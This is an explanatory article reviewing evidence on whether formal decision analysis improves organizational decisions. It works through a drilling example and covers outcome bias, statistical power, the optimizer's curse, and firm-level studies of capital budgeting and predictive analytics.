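# Does formal decision analysis improve organizations' decisions? The measured evidence

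## What is formal decision analysis, and what would it mean for it to work?

Formal decision analysis is a way of choosing among options by stating probabilities and values explicitly and computing which option looks best. Companies use it to decide whether to drill a well, build a plant or take a drug into trials, and governments use closely related methods to appraise new regulations. Ronald Howard of Stanford University named the method in a 1966 paper. The *Handbook of Decision Analysis* quotes his definition, "a body of knowledge and professional practice for the logical illumination of decision problems". It also quotes one by Howard Raiffa of Harvard, which says the method prescribes a course of action consistent with the chooser's own judgments and preferences. Raiffa's definition matters for any test of the method because a choice can be fully consistent with a person's judgments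 even when those judgments are bad.

Smith and von Winterfeldt (2004), in *Decision Analysis in Management Science*, trace the theory, which is older than the name "decision analysis", from Bernoulli and Bayes in the eighteenth century to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in the 1940s and Leonard Savage in 1954. The last three showed that anyone who accepts a few axioms about preference should choose the option with the highest expected utility. Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer developed this into a mathematical treatment of practical decisions in 1961. Howard and James Matheson then founded a consulting group at the Stanford Research Institute, from which several other firms grew.

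Oil companies were early adopters of decision analysis. They commit large sums years before any revenue, without knowing what lies underground. C. Jackson Grayson studied how independent operators chose where to drill, first in a 1958 Harvard dissertation, whose typescript the American Oil & Gas Historical Society describes, and then in a book, *Decisions under uncertainty* (1960). In extracts published by Novel Investor, Grayson writes that important decisions sometimes rested on hunches, rumours and "waves of optimism", which decision analysis was meant to replace.

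The steps hardly vary from one textbook to another. The analyst and the decision maker first frame the choice by settling what they are deciding and what they take as given. They list the options, assign probabilities to the uncertain events that matter, put a value on each outcome and compute the result. Then they vary the inputs to see which could change the answer, and often repeat the process with a better model. In his account of this cycle, reprinted in Howard and Matheson's *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (1984), Howard allots about 60% of the effort to modelling how the parts of the problem fit together, 25% to probabilities and 15% to working out what further information would be worth. Drawing decision trees is a small part of the work. Howard and Matheson complain that people who equate the method with trees confuse "surgery with the scalpel",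 and McNamee and Celona (2008), in *Decision Analysis for the Professional*, add that many analyses never need a tree. A survey that counts the firms using trees therefore measures only part of the practice.

### One well, worked through

Suppose a company holds the right to drill a single well. Drilling costs 10 million. The company's geologists put the chance of a discovery at 25%, and a discovery would be worth 60 million after paying for the well. A dry hole loses the 10 million, and walking away costs nothing. (The figures are invented, as are the variations on them below.)

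The 60 million is a net present value (NPV), which is the sum of future cash flows, discounted to today's money, less the investment. If the field would earn 11.4 million a year for ten years, the undiscounted total is 114 million, but at a discount rate of 10% a year the last payment is worth only 39% of its face value today. The ten payments together are worth about 70 million today, and subtracting the cost of the well leaves 60 million.

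Expected monetary value (EMV) brings in the chance of failure. It is the sum of each possible money outcome multiplied by its probability:

EMV of drilling = 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × (−10) = 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 million.

Walking away has an EMV of zero, so a company that goes by EMV drills. A decision tree shows the same calculation as a diagram. One fork represents the choice between drilling and walking away, and a second represents the chance of oil or a dry hole. The analyst works backwards from the tips, calculating the EMV at each chance fork and taking the branch with the highest EMV at each choice. The diagram is hardly necessary for one choice and one uncertainty, but it becomes useful when later choices depend on earlier results, as when a discovery leads to an appraisal well and only then to a decision on whether to develop the field.

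Varying the probability shows how much the decision depends on it. Drilling breaks even when the chance of a discovery is one in seven, or about 14%. Drilling is therefore the better choice whether the chance is 20% or 30%, so two geologists who disagree over those figures don't need to settle the matter before deciding.

No single well ever returns 7.5 million, though. The company will either gain 60 or lose 10, and a small company may be unable to stand many losses. Howard's answer was to encode the company's attitude to risk in a utility curve and compute a certain equivalent, the sure sum that the company would accept in exchange for the gamble. With the exponential curve that he favoured for practical work, a single number R, the risk tolerance, describes the attitude:

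certain equivalent = −R × ln(0.25 × e^(−60/R) + 0.75 × e^(10/R)).

A company with a risk tolerance of 100 million would value the well at about 3.5 million. A company with a risk tolerance of 40 million would value it at about −0.7 million and should turn it down, but should accept a half share, which it would value at about +1.3 million. The right choice differs even though the geology and the EMV are the same for both companies.

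Monte Carlo simulation addresses the other weak point, the single figure of 60 million. The size of the field, the oil price and the operating costs are all uncertain. A computer draws a value for each from its probability distribution, calculates the NPV, and repeats this thousands of times. For this well, about three runs in four would show a loss of 10 million, and the rest would range from barely profitable fields to a few very large ones. If the successful runs average 60 million, the overall average is still 7.5 million, but the company can now see the whole range of outcomes and that a loss is by far the most likely. Carl Spetzler, in a 1968 paper that Howard and Matheson reprint, observed that a probability distribution makes the executive's decision harder than a single number does, since someone still has to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

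The last tool is the value of information, the expected gain from learning something before choosing. If the company could know for certain beforehand whether the site holds oil, it would drill in the 25% of cases where there is oil and walk away in the others. Its expected value would rise to 0.25 × 60 + 0.75 × 0 = 15 million. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 15 − 7.5 = 7.5 million, all of it from avoiding dry holes, and no real survey of the site can be worth more.

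Real surveys are sometimes wrong. Suppose a survey gives a favourable reading on 80% of sites with oil and 20% of sites without. A favourable reading raises the chance of oil to 57%, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 8%, which is below the break-even point, so the company drills only after a favourable reading. This raises the company's expected value to 10.5 million, making the survey worth 3 million. A weaker survey might give a favourable reading on 60% of oil sites and 40% of dry ones. An unfavourable reading would then lower the chance of oil to 18%, which is still above the break-even point of one in seven. The survey provides information about whether there is oil, but it is worth nothing because the company drills whatever the reading.

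The value of information also depends on which options are open. In a teaching case by Howard, a man is considering a used car that may be a "lemon". A reliable tip about the car is worth $20 if he can only buy or refuse. If the dealer also offers a guarantee, the same tip is worth $28, because he can buy a lemon with the guarantee, which is better for him than refusing it.

### Which practices count

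Methods called analysis vary considerably in rigour. In a 1968 paper, Spetzler sorted investment appraisal into three grades. In the most common, the analyst makes a single best forecast of each quantity, calculates a net present value or rate of return, and leaves uncertainty to the executives' judgment. In the second, which he called risk analysis, the analyst states probabilities and uses trees or simulation to get a distribution of results. The third and most complete adds a company-wide utility curve. Spetzler interviewed 36 executives to build such a curve. He noted that a growing number of companies used risk analysis, but that the utility method was not yet in use.

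Decision trees, probabilistic appraisal of investments, risk simulation and cost-benefit analysis all count as formal analysis here. Cost-benefit analysis, in which a government adds up the money value of a rule's good and bad effects, is explicit about values but not always about probabilities. A net present value (NPV) based on a single forecast is a weaker case. It is only a component of decision analysis, so a finding that firms using it prosper (or do not) is only weak evidence about the full method. Keefer, Kirkwood and colleagues (2012), in *Perspective on Decision Analysis Applications*, surveyed applications published between 1990 and 2001 in operations research and related journals, and found a higher rate of publication than in the two decades before. This shows that the method was being used, but it is poor evidence of success, since analysts presumably prefer to write up the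 cases that went well.

### Four things that "it works" can mean

"Asking whether decision analysis works is risky. What if the answer is negative?" The decision analyst Robert Clemen wrote this in 1999, and Macmillan (2000) quotes it in *Risk, Uncertainty and Investment Decision-Making in the Upstream Oil and Gas Industry*. Clemen was thinking of the consultants and teachers who might lose clients or jobs. A more basic trouble is that people mean different things by the question. When *Decision Analysis and Its Application in the Choice Between Two Wildcat Oil Ventures* describes a model as useful to an oil producer choosing between two drilling sites, "useful" could stand for any of these claims:

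1. The forecasts are accurate. Of the wells to which geologists give a 25% chance, about a quarter find oil.
2. The analysis changes the choice. The company drills a well that it would otherwise have passed over, or the reverse.
3. The changed choice is better than the one it replaced.
4. The gain exceeds the cost of the analysis, including staff time and delay.

Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the next, as the well shows. Suppose a quarter of all the company's prospects hold oil, and its geologists assign 25% to every one of them. Their calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, is perfect. But their forecasts don't help the company choose among prospects, because the geologists cannot tell one from another, an ability Smith and von Winterfeldt call "resolution". A company that was already going to drill every prospect would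 still do so. A wrong forecast also doesn't always do harm. If the true chance of oil is 18% and the geologists say 25%, drilling is the right choice at either probability.

Decision analysis can also change a choice for the worse. If the true chance of success is 10% but the geologists still estimate 25%, the real EMV is 0.10 × 60 − 0.90 × 10 = −3 million. A cautious company that would have refused the well on instinct now drills it because of the analysis, and loses 3 million on average. Such bad inputs are a realistic worry. E. C. Capen of the oil company ARCO asked members of the Society of Petroleum Engineers to answer ten factual questions with ranges that they were, for example, 90% sure contained the correct answers. Capen reported in 1976 that they had an almost universal tendency to understate uncertainty.

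Analysis can improve an organization's choices and still cost more than it gains. Its net value per decision is roughly the share of choices it changes, times the average gain from a change, minus the cost of the analysis. Suppose each study costs 0.3 million and each changed choice gains 5 million. The company gains a net 0.2 million per study if analysis changes one choice in ten, but loses 0.05 million per study if it changes one in twenty.

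Case histories usually cover only part of this chain. Phillips recounts one of the clearer ones in *Decision Analysis for Practitioners*. A British manufacturer's best-selling product, the source of 70% of its revenue, had nearly killed a user. Over 11 months the board had repeatedly rejected a safer design. Phillips built a decision tree with the managers, and at the next meeting board members disputed its probabilities and financial values one after another. The old design came out ahead only if three of the inputs changed together, and no member believed all three changes. The board approved the new product. Its earlier rejections show what it had been deciding without the tree, so the approval is good evidence that the analysis changed its choice. The approval does not show whether the new design did better than the old one would have done. The product's later sales could not show this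 on their own either, just as one dry hole does not prove that the decision to drill was wrong.

In other cases it is unclear whether the analysis changed the decision at all. One case in Howard and Matheson's collection, based on a real company, concerns a plant with asbestos insulation. Replacing all of it was the most expensive option, and it came out best only if management would spend at least $5 to remove a one-in-a-million chance of a worker's death. Management replaced it all, but it also feared the legal and ethical consequences of doing less, and might well have made the same choice without any calculation. The case study concludes that decision analysis is an effective tool for increasing "management's confidence in its decision", which is different from improving the decision.

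An analysis that could never change a choice has no decision value, for the same reason that the weak survey was worth nothing. A single study that confirms what the company already planned to do is not wasted, because its result could have come out the other way, just as a perfect survey is not wasted when it finds oil. It would count against decision analysis if, over a long run of studies, no choice changed and no plausible result would have changed one.

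Such studies may still be useful for other reasons. Macmillan notes that breaking a decision into parts leaves an "audit trail" that managers can use to defend the choice to colleagues, partners or the public. Phillips puts most weight on agreement. People who dispute the inputs can often still agree on what to do once they see how little their differences affect the result. These are real benefits, but showing them would require different evidence, such as boards settling sooner or keeping to their decisions. Phillips also describes a session with Robb Wilmot, then head of the computer company International Computers Ltd, who was deciding how to allocate £200 million. Wilmot tried out different assumptions in the model, announced that he now knew what to do, and had the computer shut down. Phillips never learned what Wilmot decided, and writes that it does not matter. It may not matter to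 a consultant with a satisfied client, but anyone judging whether the £200 million was better spent as a result would first need to know what Wilmot decided.

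## Why can a decision not be judged by how it turned out?

The quality of a decision often doesn't match its outcome. The well in the worked example was worth drilling, even though it had a three-in-four chance of being dry. So even if Wilmot had spent the £200 million on a new line of computers and the line had made a fortune, that would not show that his session with the model had helped.

### Outcome bias

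Outcome bias means judging a decision by its result instead of by what the decision maker could have known at the time. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) reports the classic experiments. In the first, 20 students at the University of Pennsylvania read 15 short medical cases and rated the thinking behind each decision, from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). In one case, a physician decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. Two versions of the case differed only in whether the man recovered or died. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when he lived and −0.05 when he died. Across all the matched pairs of cases, the gap averaged 0.70 points.

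Each student saw both versions, and many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably narrowed the gap. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the bypass case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The gap was 1.36 points when the physician made the decision and 0.86 when the patient did.

People who say that decisions should not be judged by their results still judge them that way. Baron and Hershey asked eight of their students whether results should count, and the seven who said no had still shown the bias. In the replication, only 44 people said that results should not count, and they rated the successful operation higher than the unsuccessful one, at 1.71 against 0.96.

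Readers of a medical case might suspect that the physician knew something the text left out. Baron and Hershey therefore ran another experiment with gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where no one could have hidden knowledge. Winning raised the rating of a choice by about 10 points on a scale from −30 to 30. In their last experiment, 111 students said how willing they were to let a classmate pick card decks for them, when a red card would win money. In one condition, the classmate drew first from a deck of unknown make-up and then switched to an ordinary one. A losing card is evidence against the unknown deck, so switching makes sense after a loss but not after a win. Yet of the students who changed their minds about a classmate who had won, 13 of 14 became more willing, and of those who changed their minds about one who had lost, 12 of 15 became less willing.

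The participants in these studies were students and online workers judging strangers. Boards may do better, and Aiyer and colleagues cite work suggesting that seniority weakens the bias. Baron and Hershey also point out that someone who doesn't know what the decision maker knew can reasonably take a disaster as a sign of a bad decision, and that people can learn about the odds from a series of similar decisions. That suggests ignoring single results and comparing success rates over many decisions.

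### Chance

The trouble is how many decisions this takes. Suppose 30% of a company's projects succeed and better analysis would raise the rate to 35%. The company compares projects that had the analysis with projects that did not. It wants an 80% chance of detecting the improvement (the "power" of the test) and accepts a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The number of projects it needs in each group is

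n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.35 × 0.65) / (0.35 − 0.30)² ≈ 7.85 × 0.4375 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,370.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The middle term measures how much success counts vary by luck. The formula divides by the square of the improvement, so small improvements take many projects to detect. Detecting a rise in the success rate from 30% to 40% would take about 350 projects in each group, and a rise from 30% to 50% would take about 90.

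A company that completed 20 projects a year in each group would need nearly 70 years to detect the five-point improvement. With 100 projects in each group, it would have about a 12% chance of detecting it, and about one time in five the group with the better analysis would have fewer successes. But five more discoveries per hundred wells would be worth 350 million in the drilling example, because each discovery leaves the company 70 million better off than a dry hole.

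Even 1,370 is optimistic, because the formula assumes that projects succeed or fail independently and that the two groups started out alike. A fall in the oil price hurts every well at once, so a thousand wells provide less evidence than a thousand independent trials. Managers also choose which projects to analyse. If they reserve full analysis for the hardest decisions, it will look harmful, and if only the best-run divisions use it, it will look better than it is. Assigning analysis to projects at random would solve this selection problem, but the company would still need a large number of projects.

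### The missing counterfactual

A success rate also covers only the projects that went ahead. Judging what an analysis was worth requires knowing what the organization would have decided without it, and what would have followed. The British manufacturer's board had rejected the safer design so often that its decision without the tree was fairly clear, which is unusual. The outcome of a rejected option is even harder to observe. Baron and Hershey could tell people what a rejected gamble would have paid, but they note that in medicine the forgone outcome is "usually unknown". Much the same is true in business. If an analysis persuades a company not to drill a site, the company won't learn whether it saved 10 million because the site was dry or missed out on 60 million because it held oil, unless a rival drills there.

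This makes the success rate a poor target as well as a noisy measure. Suppose a company has 100 prospects with the same payoffs as the example well, half with a 40% chance of oil and half with a 20% chance. If it drills them all, 30% succeed and the expected gain is 1,100 million. If it drills only the better half, the success rate rises to 40% but the expected gain falls to 900 million, because each weaker prospect has an expected gain of 4 million. An auditor who saw only the drilled wells would wrongly conclude that the company's decisions had improved.

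Researchers often use a model to predict what the other choice would have produced. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) looked at 55 *Management Science* papers that estimated a model from past data, used it to choose better decisions and reported a gain. All but two calculated the gain from a model's predictions, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

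They then tested the practice on a scheme for placing refugees in cities where a model predicts that they will find work. Published evaluations had put the gain in employment at 22% to 75%. Bastani and colleagues built artificial data, closely matched to the real setting, in which no placement rule could beat random placement. The published method still showed a gain of around 60%, so it can show a large gain where none exists. The real schemes may still help. One of the teams behind them has started estimating the gains without a model, and Bastani and colleagues describe its preliminary results as promising. The papers in the survey concern statistical rules for areas such as pricing and healthcare, not boardroom decisions, but a company that estimates the benefit of its decision analysis using that analysis's own forecasts is open to the same error.

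### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The optimizer's curse* that an organization that picks the option with the highest estimate should expect the result to be worse than estimated, on average, even if its forecasts are unbiased. This is because an option is more likely to have the highest estimate if its value was overestimated.

Suppose ten projects are each worth 50 million. An analyst's estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 10 million, so about two in three fall between 40 and 60 million. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. On average, the highest of three such estimates is 0.85 standard deviations above the true value, and the highest of ten is 1.54 above, according to Smith and Winkler's figures, reproduced in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019). The chosen project would therefore appear to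 be worth an average of 58.5 million with three projects and 65.4 million with ten. With ten, it would appear 15.4 million better than the average project, but the company would have done just as well by choosing at random.

Ben-Haim gives a short proof that covers unequal projects too. In it, A is the project the company picks, and B is the project that is really best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, or the company would not have picked A. A's true value is no higher than B's. So A's error, meaning its estimate minus its true value, is at least as high as B's. B's error averages zero, because the estimates are unbiased and B is the best project whatever its estimate is. A's error must therefore average zero or more.

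The disappointment is greatest when all the projects are equally valuable. When their true values differ, the highest estimate more often belongs to the best project, and the disappointment shrinks, though more slowly than the 2006 paper stated. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) reports an error in the original simulation, which a consultant had noticed. With three projects whose true values lie 10 million apart, and the same estimation errors as before, the company picks the best one 73% of the time and overestimates its choice by 5.4 million on average, rather than the 2.2 million first reported. Shared errors also reduce the effect. If every plan for developing an oil field rests on one estimate of the oil in place, a mistake in that figure raises or lowers the estimated values of all the plans together and favours none of them.

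The statistician Andrew Gelman, in a blog post also called *The optimizer's curse* (2026), stresses that the curse affects the estimate of value, not the decision. Picking the highest estimate may still be the best the company can do. But the curse makes two common checks on analysts misleading. A company whose projects earn less than forecast may wrongly blame its analysts for optimism. And a company that adds up the forecast advantage of every option its analysts recommended will overstate their contribution, which matters when companies publish such totals.

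Smith and Winkler's correction is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and combine it with a prior, meaning what the company would have expected of such a project before the study. If both the prior and the errors follow bell curves, the corrected value is

prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean), where w = (prior SD)² / ((prior SD)² + (error SD)²).

If projects of this kind average 50 million with a standard deviation (SD) of 10 million, and the errors in the estimates also have an SD of 10 million, then w is one half and an estimate of 70 million shrinks to 60 million. If the projects are all equally good, the prior SD is zero, so every estimate shrinks to 50 million and the imaginary gain disappears.

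When all the estimates are equally reliable and share a prior, shrinking them does not change their ranking, so the company makes the same choice with a revised forecast. Shrinking can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. For example, suppose a familiar project is estimated at 65 million with an error SD of 5 million, and a novel one at 70 million with an error SD of 20 million. With the same prior, the familiar project shrinks to 62 million and the novel one to 54 million, so the company should switch to the familiar project.

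The prior is hard to find. Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities are supposed to come from, and readers raised the same objection under *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online explanation of the method. Ben-Haim proposes setting a minimum acceptable value and choosing the option that would still meet it under the largest errors. A company could instead estimate the prior from its past projects, but it has results only for those it approved, so it again lacks the counterfactual.

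### Rating the process instead

Many decision analysts therefore rate how an organization made a decision and ignore the result. The psychologist Ward Edwards, whom Baron and Hershey quote, wrote that a decision "is therefore a bet", to be judged by the stakes and the odds. A rating of decision quality usually covers six elements:

- framing: the organization is working on the right problem
- options: it has several that really differ
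- information: its facts and probabilities are reliable
- values: it has settled what it wants and what it would trade for what
- reasoning: the choice follows from the other elements
- commitment: the people who must act will do so

Raters can give such a rating on the day of the decision, without knowing what would have happened under a different choice. If they score the decision before they know the result, they also avoid outcome bias. The rating may well help a board notice that it has only one real option.

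Scoring decisions on these six elements is close to circular as evidence that decision analysis works, though, because most of the elements are steps of decision analysis. A company that pays analysts to set out options, probabilities and values will score well whether or not it earns more as a result. Showing that high scores lead to better outcomes would require comparing the two, which again raises the problems of sample size and the missing counterfactual.

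A rater can also miss the error that matters most. The company whose geologists say 25% when the true chance of oil is 10% loses 3 million a well on average, even if it has a clear frame, correct arithmetic and a committed management. The results of about 55 wells would be enough to tell 10% from 25%, by the same kind of calculation as before. Results can therefore partly test the information element, at least where an organization makes many similar forecasts and keeps a record of them, but they can't test framing or values in this way.

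There seems to be little published evidence on whether trained raters would give the same boardroom decision the same score. The nearest evidence comes from untrained people in Aiyer and colleagues' replication. Among those who read that the physician had chosen the operation and it had failed, ratings of the decision had a standard deviation of 1.55 points on a scale from −3 to 3, so two of these people picked at random would typically differ by more than a point and a half. Those who read that the operation had succeeded agreed more closely, with a standard deviation of 0.84. Trained raters with a detailed scoring guide might do much better. But close agreement would show only that they apply the same standards, and people trained in the same firm might do that even if the standards don't lead to better decisions.

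## Do firms with more sophisticated investment appraisal perform better?

One good or bad result is weak evidence of the quality of a decision, so researchers have compared the performance of whole companies. Most of their studies concern capital budgeting, which is how a company chooses its long-term investments. In finance textbooks, a method is "sophisticated" if it discounts future cash flows and allows for risk. "Naive" methods include the payback period, which is the time a project takes to earn back its cost, and the accounting rate of return, which is profit as a percentage of the money invested. Two projects that each cost 10 million and earn 5 million a year both have a payback period of two years, even if one closes after the second year and the other runs for ten.

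Sophistication in this sense is only part of decision analysis. Studies of oil companies are more directly relevant because they measure the use of decision analysis itself. *Capital Budgeting and Corporate Performance* (1981) describes a "tacit assumption" in textbooks and research papers that adopting advanced methods will improve performance. Most studies that tested this assumption did not support it.

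### The company comparisons

Thomas Klammer's 1973 study, one of the early tests, found no consistent association between companies' performance and how they appraised investments, although more of them were adopting sophisticated methods. He suggested that marketing, product development, recruitment and labour relations might affect profits more than appraisal methods did.

Klammer measured sophistication only by the financial techniques a company used, according to *Capital Budgeting Sophistication and Performance*, a Göteborg master's thesis by Axelsson, Jakovicka and Kheddache (2002) that reviews six such studies. Later researchers scored the whole process, from finding projects to approving them. Of the six studies, only Kim's (1982), which scored American companies on nine activities, reports a significant positive link with performance. But Axelsson and colleagues describe Kim's model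 as a simple regression, with sophistication as the only explanatory variable. Large companies might be both more profitable and more likely to employ people who can calculate an NPV. If so, leaving company size out of the model would make sophistication appear to improve performance even if it had no effect.

The other five studies found negative links, most of them too weak to distinguish from chance. They include Richard Pike's 1984 study of British companies and a 2001 study of American ones by Farragher, Kleiman and Sahu, *The Association Between the Use of Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Practices*. Both used more detailed scores than Kim's and allowed for other differences between companies. Axelsson and colleagues then ran their own test on Swedish companies, but they had too little data to complete it. The results they got were mostly negative and statistically insignificant.

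Two other studies are less discouraging. Chadwell-Hatfield, Goitein and colleagues found "mixed support" for finance theory among 118 American manufacturers (*Financial Criteria, Capital Budgeting Techniques, And Risk Analysis Of Manufacturing Firms*). A later survey by Klammer and colleagues found that the use of sophisticated techniques was related to income and cash flow as a share of assets, but also to total assets and capital spending, so company size could again explain the result.

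### Before and after adoption

Comparing companies at one point in time cannot show whether the appraisal method affected profits or profits affected the choice of method. Haka, Gordon and Pinches (1985), in *Sophisticated Capital Budgeting Selection Techniques and Firm Performance*, used a stronger design. They matched companies that had switched from naive to sophisticated methods with companies that still used naive ones, allowing for industry, size and risk, and compared the two groups' stock market returns before and after the switch. They concluded that adopting sophisticated methods does not, in itself, lead to superior performance.

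This design is stronger because it removes the effect of any lasting difference between the groups, such as better managers, and of any shock that hits both equally, such as a recession. Suppose the adopters earned 6% a year before the switch and 9% after it, while the matched companies earned 10% throughout. In a survey taken after the switch, the adopters would be one point behind, and the new method would look harmful. The before-and-after comparison would show that they had gained three points on the others.

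A comparison over time can't separate the effect of the switch from other changes that happen to adopters at the same time. Haka and colleagues suggest that companies may adopt sophisticated methods when they are under economic stress, as one of several policies for recovery. If an adopter's market keeps shrinking after the switch, its losses could hide a benefit from the new methods. This problem is worse in a study of a single point in time, which compares struggling adopters with healthy companies. But stress can also make the methods look better than they are, because a company that adopts them in its worst year will often recover somewhat anyway, and any cost cuts it makes that year will help too. The stress hypothesis is a good reason not to conclude from the negative links that the methods do harm, but it doesn't show that they help.

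Randomly assigning appraisal methods to companies would settle the question. Some researchers have run randomized trials of other management aids with firms, but apparently nobody has done so for corporate investment appraisal. *Determinants of Financial Performance*, a review of 320 studies of why some companies and industries outperform others, found no controlled experiment among them.

### How large a benefit could these studies have missed?

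A study of share returns could probably miss quite a large benefit. Share returns are a natural measure because the methods are supposed to make shareholders richer, but they are very noisy. If a study has 50 matched pairs, and the gap between the annual returns of two matched companies has a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, then the average gap over five years has a standard error of 40/√250, or about 2.5 points a year. With the same 80% power and 5% risk of a false alarm as in the earlier calculation, the study could reliably detect only a gain of at least about 7 points a year. It would usually miss a method that added one point a year, which would leave shareholders about 5% richer after five years. Axelsson and colleagues add that investors may not know that a company has changed its methods.

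Accounting profits are steadier, but they respond slowly. If a company replaces a tenth of its assets each year and better appraisal adds 2 percentage points to the return on new investments, its overall return rises by only 0.2 points after one year and 0.6 points after three.

Some studies may also have misclassified companies. *A Critique of Capital Budgeting Questionnaires* argues that badly designed surveys overstated how many companies used discounting. If a fifth of the companies in each group belong in the other, the measured gap is 60% of the true one. If only certain kinds of company benefit, the average across all companies would also understate their gain. *DCF Techniques and Nonfinancial Measures in Capital Budgeting* (2011) found that firms with standardized products relied more on discounted cash flow. It also found that firms whose methods suited their products were more satisfied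 with their capital budgeting, though satisfaction is a weak measure of success.

The remaining explanation is that companies use the right formula with poor inputs. *Presidential Address* (Graham, 2022), which surveyed chief financial officers, found that companies base decisions on miscalibrated internal forecasts that they trust only two years ahead. Most large investments run much longer.

The discount rate is often wrong as well. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected 7,000 figures that some 3,000 companies in 20 countries had mentioned in calls with stock analysts. The discount rates averaged about 3 percentage points more than the companies' cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders require, which in theory they should match. Most companies revise their rate less than once every five years. The rate affects decisions, since a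 company that raises it invests less in the following year. A project that costs 65 million and earns 11.4 million a year for ten years has an NPV of about 5 million at a discount rate of 10%, but about −3 million at 13%. A company that uses the higher rate by mistake will turn down a good project, even though its method is sophisticated.

Companies with higher discount rates earn higher returns on the projects they accept. But they may look better while passing up other investments that would have made money, like an oil company that drills only its best prospects. Gormsen and Huber also find that many companies misjudge their own cost of capital. Using an economic model, they estimate that this lowers productivity across the economy by 5%. The estimate is not a measurement, but it suggests that how well companies apply the method could matter a great deal.

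About 90% of large companies now use discount rates, so few remain as a comparison group. In *Modern Capital Budgeting and Firm Decisions*, Huber and De Rosa are therefore studying the period when companies adopted the methods. They are using annual reports to date each company's adoption, in a dataset that runs from the 1960s to 2010. These dates would allow comparisons like Haka and colleagues', including a check on whether companies were already in trouble when they switched.

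### Studies of single decisions

Other researchers compare decisions instead of companies, because a whole firm's results can hide the effect of one good choice. Dean and Sharfman (1996), in *Does decision process matter?*, studied 52 strategic decisions in 24 companies. The parts of the decision process they looked at were political behaviour and "procedural rationality", roughly how far managers gathered relevant information and relied on analysing it. They found that the process was related to the decision's success even after they allowed for how favourable the business environment was and how well the company carried the decision out.

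This is better evidence than most, partly because the study followed decisions over time. But a sample of 52 decisions is only large enough to reliably detect correlations of about 0.4 or more. Managers also don't choose their procedures at random. Dean and Sharfman (1993) studied 57 decisions in 24 companies in an earlier paper, *Procedural Rationality in the Strategic Decision‐Making Process*, and found that procedural rationality was related to competitive threat, outside control and the uncertainty of the issue. Any of these could also affect success.

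The popular claim that process matters six times as much as analysis comes from a much larger survey. Lovallo and Sibony (2010), in *The case for behavioral strategy*, asked managers about 1,048 major decisions from the previous five years, including acquisitions, new products and large capital projects. The managers reported how far they had applied 17 practices. Eight concerned the quantity and detail of the analysis, such as building a detailed financial model. The other nine concerned the process, such as discussing views that contradicted the senior leader's. Of the differences in performance that a regression could explain, process accounted for 53%, analysis for 8%, and features of the industry and company for 39%. The explained differences may be a small part of the total.

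In the same survey, the gap between process and analysis is smaller when the outcome is return on investment. Among the 673 decisions with that data, the quarter with the best process returned 6.9 percentage points more than the quarter with the worst. The difference between the best and worst quarters for analysis was 5.3 points, more than three-quarters as large. Both results can be true because good process and good analysis tend to occur together. Lovallo and Sibony found almost no decisions with a very strong process and very poor analysis. This overlap makes it hard to separate the contributions of process and analysis in a regression.

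One of the practices labeled "process" was exploring the major uncertainties explicitly, which is a central part of decision analysis. The survey is therefore weak evidence against decision analysis, though it is better evidence against adding detail to a financial model that nobody will challenge.

The study's most serious weakness is that managers described both the process and the result when they already knew how the decision had turned out. That knowledge could bias their description of the process, a problem Lovallo and Sibony call the halo effect. They tried to limit it by having managers list several decisions before settling on one, and by leaving the questions about performance until the end, but managers still knew the outcome under both steps.

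A small bias of this kind can create a large apparent effect. Suppose process makes no difference and half of all decisions succeed, but managers remember the process behind a success as half a standard deviation better than that behind a failure. Then about 66% of the decisions in the top quarter for remembered process will be successes, against 34% in the bottom quarter. In the online repeat of the bypass case, knowing the outcome produced a gap more than twice as large as half a standard deviation. Executives aren't always flattering about their companies, though. In another McKinsey survey that Lovallo and Sibony cite, only 28% of 2,207 executives said their companies' strategic decisions were generally good.

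### Predictive analytics in factories

The best large-sample evidence is about predictive analytics, not investment appraisal. For *The Power of Prediction* (2021), Brynjolfsson, Jin and McElheran worked with the US Census Bureau to ask more than 30,000 American factories how often they relied on statistical models to forecast such things as demand or production. The law required factories to respond, and about 71% did. They described their practice in 2015 and recalled what it had been in 2010.

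Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that factories that used predictive analytics had about 2.9% higher sales than others with the same labour, capital and materials. The gap fell to about 1.5%, or $464,000 a year for an average factory, when the researchers also allowed for computer equipment, workers' education and management practices. Other differences between users and non-users can therefore account for about half of the gap in a simple comparison.

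They made two further checks on whether the forecasting caused the gain, one of which was on timing. Factories that adopted between 2010 and 2015 did no better than non-adopters until 2013, then pulled ahead in 2014. This makes it unlikely that their success came first and paid for the software, though a new manager could have brought in both the forecasting and other improvements.

The other check used government rules that require some factories to collect data, for instance on emissions. The rules lead these factories to use more predictive analytics regardless of expected profit, so any extra productivity among them should come from the analytics. This estimate was nearly six times as large as the ordinary one. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that errors in the survey answers had lowered the ordinary estimate, or that the rules helped backward factories most. But the rules might also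 raise productivity directly, because managers can use the data they collect to improve a factory without any forecasting model. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe how Alcoa's drive for worker safety produced data on its equipment and working practices, which managers then used to improve both.

Almost all the gains went to factories that also had substantial computer equipment, many educated workers or a continuous-flow production process. The working-paper version of *The Power of Prediction* adds managerial capacity. If investment appraisal similarly helps only companies with good data and people who can use it, researchers would learn little about its benefits just by counting which companies have adopted it.

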